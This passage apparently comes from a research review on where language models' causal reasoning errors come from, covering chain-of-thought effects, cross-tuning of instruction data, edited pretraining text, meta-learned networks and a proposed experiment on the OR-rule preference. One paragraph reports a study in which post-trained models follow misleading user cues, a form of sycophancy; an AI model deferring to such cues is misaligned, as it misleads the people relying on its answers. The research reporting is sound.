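| Collider bias | 50.7% / 58.6% | 56.9% / 94.5% | 73.1% / 69.7% |

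The first type requires a weighted average, and reasoning made all three models almost perfect at it. The last type requires no arithmetic, but the model has to recognise that a correlation produced by selection doesn't imply an effect. For example, if a college admits applicants who are good at either sport or mathematics, the two can be negatively correlated among its students although neither affects the other. Reasoning helped GPT-5.5 a great deal with this type, GPT-5.2 only a little, and GPT-5.6 Sol not at all. Its benefits were also uneven in the earlier experiments on explaining away.

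An apparent gain can also come from a change in how often a model answers "yes". Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two worked examples, told it that it was an expert, and asked it to think step by step. Its F1 score on Corr2Cause rose from 21.7 to 25.4, but its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 52.0%, because it answered "yes" more often, including when the correct answer was "no". In tests by Zečević and colleagues, worked examples raised OPT's score on causal chains from 20% to 80%. But the model had started giving nearly every question the same answer, and always answering "yes" would have scored 75%.

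Deliberation can make people worse at some tasks. Liu and colleagues used such tasks to find problems where chain of thought might worsen models' performance. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three where it did: judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar, recognising faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. In the grammar task, people can pick up the pattern from examples, but having to explain their reasoning in words disrupts this, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026).

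None of the three tasks is causal. *BrainBench* (2026) comes closer, because its trick questions include some about everyday physics. On these, extended thinking sometimes led a model away from a correct first answer. Rating a drug after seeing a series of patients may resemble the grammar task, since the learner must absorb frequencies from many examples. But students who were asked to estimate recovery rates along the way had weaker causal illusions, so putting the evidence into words may help with drug ratings. Researchers could test this by showing people and models the same patients one at a time and asking half of each group to explain their reasoning before rating the drug.

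## Experiments that separate data, algorithm and environment

To find out where a model's error came from, researchers have to change one of the training data, the learning algorithm or the evidence while keeping the other two fixed. Joshi and colleagues did this on a small scale by changing only the word order of their fine-tuning texts. Most of the larger experiments study biases that aren't causal, but their methods would work for causal errors too.

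### Swapping instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues started with two pretrained language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and each model's instruction dataset (Tulu-2 for OLMo, Flan for T5). They fine-tuned both models on both datasets, which they call cross-tuning, using three random seeds for each combination. They measured 32 biases, mostly by comparing answers to two versions of a question. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a resource to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and positive scores mean a bias in the human direction.

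With 32 scores for each model, the researchers could calculate how far apart any two models were. In the table, the silhouette score is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.028 |
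| Chance | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.014 |

Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, so Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. They found the same pattern in six models that other teams had made by fine-tuning Llama 2 or Mistral. The effect is modest, though, since the groups overlap heavily even when models are grouped by pretraining.

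"Pretraining" here also covers more than human text. T5 is larger than OLMo, has a different architecture, and learned by filling gaps in text instead of predicting the next word. Any of these differences could have made the two models' biases differ. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in design, so architecture is a less likely explanation for that pair, but their developers haven't published the pretraining text. Pretraining text can also come from other models. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), the developers of Qwen2.5 used earlier instruction-trained models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

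Only three of the 32 biases are clearly about causes. One is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their situation, and its average score was close to zero in all four combinations. Another is the tendency to credit oneself for successes and blame circumstances for failures, which had average scores between 0.06 and 0.16. The third is the illusion of control:

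| Model and instruction data | Score in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.12 | 0.10 |
| OLMo, Flan | 0.37, 0.23, 0.11 | 0.23 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.08, −0.09, 0.00 | −0.01 |
| T5, Flan | −0.03, 0.00, 0.40 | 0.12 |

On average, OLMo scored 0.11 higher than T5, and models trained on Flan scored 0.13 higher than those trained on Tulu-2. Pretraining therefore mattered no more than instruction data for this bias. Changing only the random seed could shift the score by up to 0.43, so three runs are too few to attribute the bias to either.

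In other studies, post-training had a larger effect. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the share of prompts on which Olmo-3-7B showed a bias rose from 17.8% to 35.8% after instruction training. In the study of sycophancy, pretrained models almost never followed misleading cues in a prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user, but models with further training did. Both findings are compatible with the cross-tuning results if pretraining influences which biases a model is prone to and later training influences how strongly they appear. In the Olmo study, the biases that persisted when the question was reworded were the most likely to match the pretrained model's preferred answer.

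### Changing the pretraining text

A more direct test would be to pretrain the same model on different texts, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive. It is feasible with smaller models. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) trained nine models by pairing each of three architectures with each of three text collections, all containing 89 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). That design can separate the effects of text and architecture, although the study was about bias in generated text and in opioid prescriptions.

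Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, went further and edited a single feature of the text. They took simple stories and, in some versions, replaced a share of the correct "an"s with "a". They then trained small language models from scratch on each version and tested whether the models had learned to write "an" before a vowel.

| Share of "an"s replaced | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|
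| 0% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% |

Only this feature of the text changed, so the text must have caused the difference. The same method could show whether a learning system's causal error depends on how often writers make it.

The effect was harder to produce in the other direction. Models trained on ordinary web text learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", but later in the same training run they switched to the more common "he". The web text still contained examples of the correct pattern, but the models didn't relearn the rule even when such examples were made three times as frequent as in the stories, where the models had kept it. A model could therefore fail to apply an AND rule even though its training text describes AND rules, and adding more descriptions might not help. If adding them changed nothing, that would be weak evidence that the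 original error didn't come from text.

The same edit can also have different effects in different text collections. Yahia and colleagues report that keeping only the highest-rated 10% of documents raised a measure of stereotyping by 3.70 percentage points in one collection and lowered it by 1.85 in another. Across ten random seeds, overall scores differed by at most 3.94 points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by 19.44. An experiment on a particular error therefore needs many training runs.

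### Networks that never read human text

If a network trained only on artificial problems makes a human-like error, human text isn't necessary for that error. (A language model with the same error could still have learned it from text.)

Many of these experiments use meta-learning, which means training on many small learning problems, as Schubert and colleagues did with their bandit players. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier example from 2020, in which Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks to estimate probabilities.

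Suppose 10% of patients have an illness, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. For a patient with a positive test, the probability of illness is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%.

Someone who ignores how rare the illness is would answer 80%, an error called base-rate neglect. Someone who gives the test too little weight would stay close to 10%, an error called conservatism. People make both errors, and so did Dasgupta's network when it had only one hidden unit, which forced its whole calculation through a single number.

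A network that small can't do the full calculation for every problem, so it has to use a shortcut that works well on average. The best shortcut depends on which problems the network trains on, so the error would come from the algorithm and the environment together. A 2022 study by Binz and colleagues supports this. They limited the complexity of a network that had to choose between options by comparing their features. The network relied on a single feature when it was given information about which features mattered most, and counted all features equally when it was given only whether each one was good or bad. Psychologists had already proposed both shortcuts as descriptions of human decisions.

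Networks can also learn to reason correctly about causes without human text. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on games that each had five variables, one hidden, and a new causal graph. An agent had four steps to collect evidence. The game then set one variable to −5, and the agent picked a variable and received that variable's value as its reward.

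Correlations could mislead the agent. Suppose A causes half of the variation in B, and B tends to be low when A is high. If B happens to be −5, the best guess for A is about +2.5. But if the game sets B to −5, A stays near its usual value of 0, because B does not cause A. An agent relying on the correlation might pick A and earn nothing.

One version of the agent could only observe. At each step, it chose a variable and saw a case in which that variable happened to equal 5. On causal graphs it had never seen, this agent earned more than the best possible strategy based on correlations alone. Its advantage appeared only when the variable in the final question had a cause, which is when correlations are misleading. The agent was trained only with rewards, and nobody had programmed it with rules about causes.

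More recent work examines how such a network reaches its answers. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, trained 45 tiny networks of the type used in language models on sequences of letters. Each sequence represented one cause and two effects in random order. If an effect matches its cause 80% of the time, one effect indicates the cause with 80% probability, and two effects that agree indicate it with

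0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%.

Once the networks had seen the cause, one effect made almost no difference to their prediction of the other. This follows the correct rule, which psychologists call screening off. Rehder and Waldmann studied people's failures to follow it. Learning to predict sequences therefore doesn't by itself produce this human error, at least in a network this small with such clean data.

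The networks did make a different error. For one set of letters, the training never asked them to predict the cause after both effects. When tested on this set, they gave about the right probability after one effect but were too cautious after two. Mohammadpour and Franke traced this to a late processing step that normally strengthens the prediction as evidence accumulates, but did so less for the combinations missing from training. The error resembles human conservatism, but it depended on a gap in the training data. The researchers didn't test people, who might handle such a gap differently.

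### The same learner with different evidence

Researchers can also keep the learner the same and change what it observes. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues trained a second agent that could set a variable to 5, rather than only find cases where it happened to be 5. Overall, this agent did only marginally better than the observing agent, but it did much better when the hidden variable was a confounder for the variable in the final question. The two agents had the same architecture, training method and number of steps, so the observing agent's mistakes in those games came from the evidence it could get.

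But each agent had trained only with its own type of evidence, so the agents had probably learned different ways of using evidence. A stricter experiment would train one agent with both types and vary only which type it sees in the test.

GPT-4o still made mistakes about AND machines when it was given the ideal explorer's records, which allowed only one answer. An error that remains with such evidence must come from the learner. But changing the evidence can't show whether the error came from the learner's training data or its algorithm.

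Who chooses the evidence also affects performance. In the 2019 study, agents that chose which variables to observe or set did better than agents for which the program chose at random. Similarly, adults who explored the blicket machine did better than those who watched. An experiment on how learners interpret evidence should therefore give all of them the same records.

### A design for the OR preference

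Language models tend to expect OR rules, as adults do. To find out why, researchers could vary text, architecture and evidence in a single experiment.

Researchers would begin with one large body of text and remove as many descriptions of causes working alone or together as they could find. They would then make two versions by inserting their own descriptions. In the mostly-OR text, 90% of these would have the form "either the lever or the pedal starts the pump", and 10% the form "the lever and the pedal start the pump only together". The mostly-AND text would reverse these percentages. Everything else would stay the same, and neither text would mention blickets.

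Two kinds of network would be trained on each text to predict the next word. One would be a transformer, the architecture of most language models, which can use every earlier word directly. The other would be a recurrent network of the same size, which processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The researchers would train each of the four combinations of text and network with ten random seeds, for a total of 40 networks. Each network would need to be large enough to follow a simple prompt, perhaps a billion parameters, as in Yahia and colleagues' comparison of text mixtures.

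In the test, each network would read records from machines with four objects, of which A and B are the blickets. All records would mention that the machine lights up with all four objects on it and stays dark when empty. Beyond that, there would be two kinds of record:

| Record | If the rule is AND | If the rule is OR |
|---|---|---|
| Each object alone | The machine never lights up | It lights up for A and for B |
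| All objects except one | It goes dark without A or without B | It always stays lit |

Every record is consistent with only one of the two rules, so a network that outputs the other rule is clearly wrong. But some records are harder to interpret than others. The AND machine fails every time the researchers test an object alone, and the OR machine never changes when they remove objects.

The prompt would define an invented name for each rule, and the researchers would swap the names in half the prompts. Otherwise, a network trained on the mostly-OR text might choose the OR answer just because its wording was more familiar. If the networks also need practice with the format, all of them should get the same brief training, with equal numbers of AND and OR machines.

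The result for each network would be an OR score:

OR score = percentage of AND machines it calls OR − percentage of OR machines it calls AND.

A network that misjudges 40% of the AND machines and 10% of the OR machines would score +30. A perfect network and one that guesses would both score 0, so the researchers would also have to report accuracy.

### What each result would mean

The table shows the OR scores that four explanations predict. The numbers are invented, and only their pattern matters.

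| Text | Network | Record | Data | Algorithm | Environment | Data and algorithm interact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly OR | Transformer | Alone | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Mostly OR | Transformer | Removal | +30 | +30 | −30 | +30 |
| Mostly OR | Recurrent | Alone | +30 | 0 | +30 | 0 |
| Mostly OR | Recurrent | Removal | +30 | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Mostly AND | Transformer | Alone | −30 | +30 | +30 | −30 |
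| Mostly AND | Transformer | Removal | −30 | +30 | −30 | −30 |
| Mostly AND | Recurrent | Alone | −30 | 0 | +30 | 0 |
| Mostly AND | Recurrent | Removal | −30 | 0 | −30 | 0 |

All four explanations predict the same score in the first row. Most existing tests of language models are probably close to this row, because their games begin with most objects off the machine and they use transformers trained on human text, which may describe OR causes more often. That would explain why so many tests have found the preference without identifying its source.

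If the preference came from the training data, its direction would depend on the text, not on the network or record. If it came from the architecture, it would appear in only one kind of network and persist when the text or record changed. If it came from the environment, it would reverse when the researchers removed objects instead of testing each one alone.

In the last column, the transformer learns the preference from text and the recurrent network doesn't. Changing the text shifts the transformer's score by 60 points and the recurrent network's by 0, so the effect of the data depends on the algorithm. It would then make little sense to attribute the error to the data or the algorithm alone, because both are needed to produce it.

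Another plausible result is that networks might rely on what they learned from text only when a record looks uninformative. With objects tested alone, networks trained on the mostly-OR text would then mistake some AND machines for OR machines and score +30, while those trained on the mostly-AND text would score 0. With removal records, the first group would score 0, and the second would mistake some OR machines for AND machines and score −30. The text would therefore affect errors on AND machines only when objects are tested alone, and errors on OR machines only with removal records. But changing the text would shift the score by 30 points with either record, so the score alone would make text and evidence seem to contribute independently. The researchers should therefore publish the separate error rates for AND and OR machines as well as the score.

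If all eight scores were about +30, the cause would have to be something that didn't vary, such as next-word training, the rest of the text or the wording of the prompt. If the two texts produced the same scores, the researchers would also have to check whether the inserted descriptions were too rare to matter, for instance by training additional networks on texts that contain more of these descriptions.

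Even a clear effect of the text wouldn't show that the networks had inherited a human error. The inserted descriptions contain no mistakes, so a network trained on the mostly-OR text would have learned a reasonable expectation and then relied on it too much. Testing for inheritance would require another pair of texts that describe the same machines equally often. In one, the narrators would judge every machine correctly. In the other, they would see evidence of an AND rule and still conclude that a single object had activated the machine, as many adults did in the experiments by Lucas and colleagues. If only the second text raised the OR score, the networks would have learned the error from people who made it.
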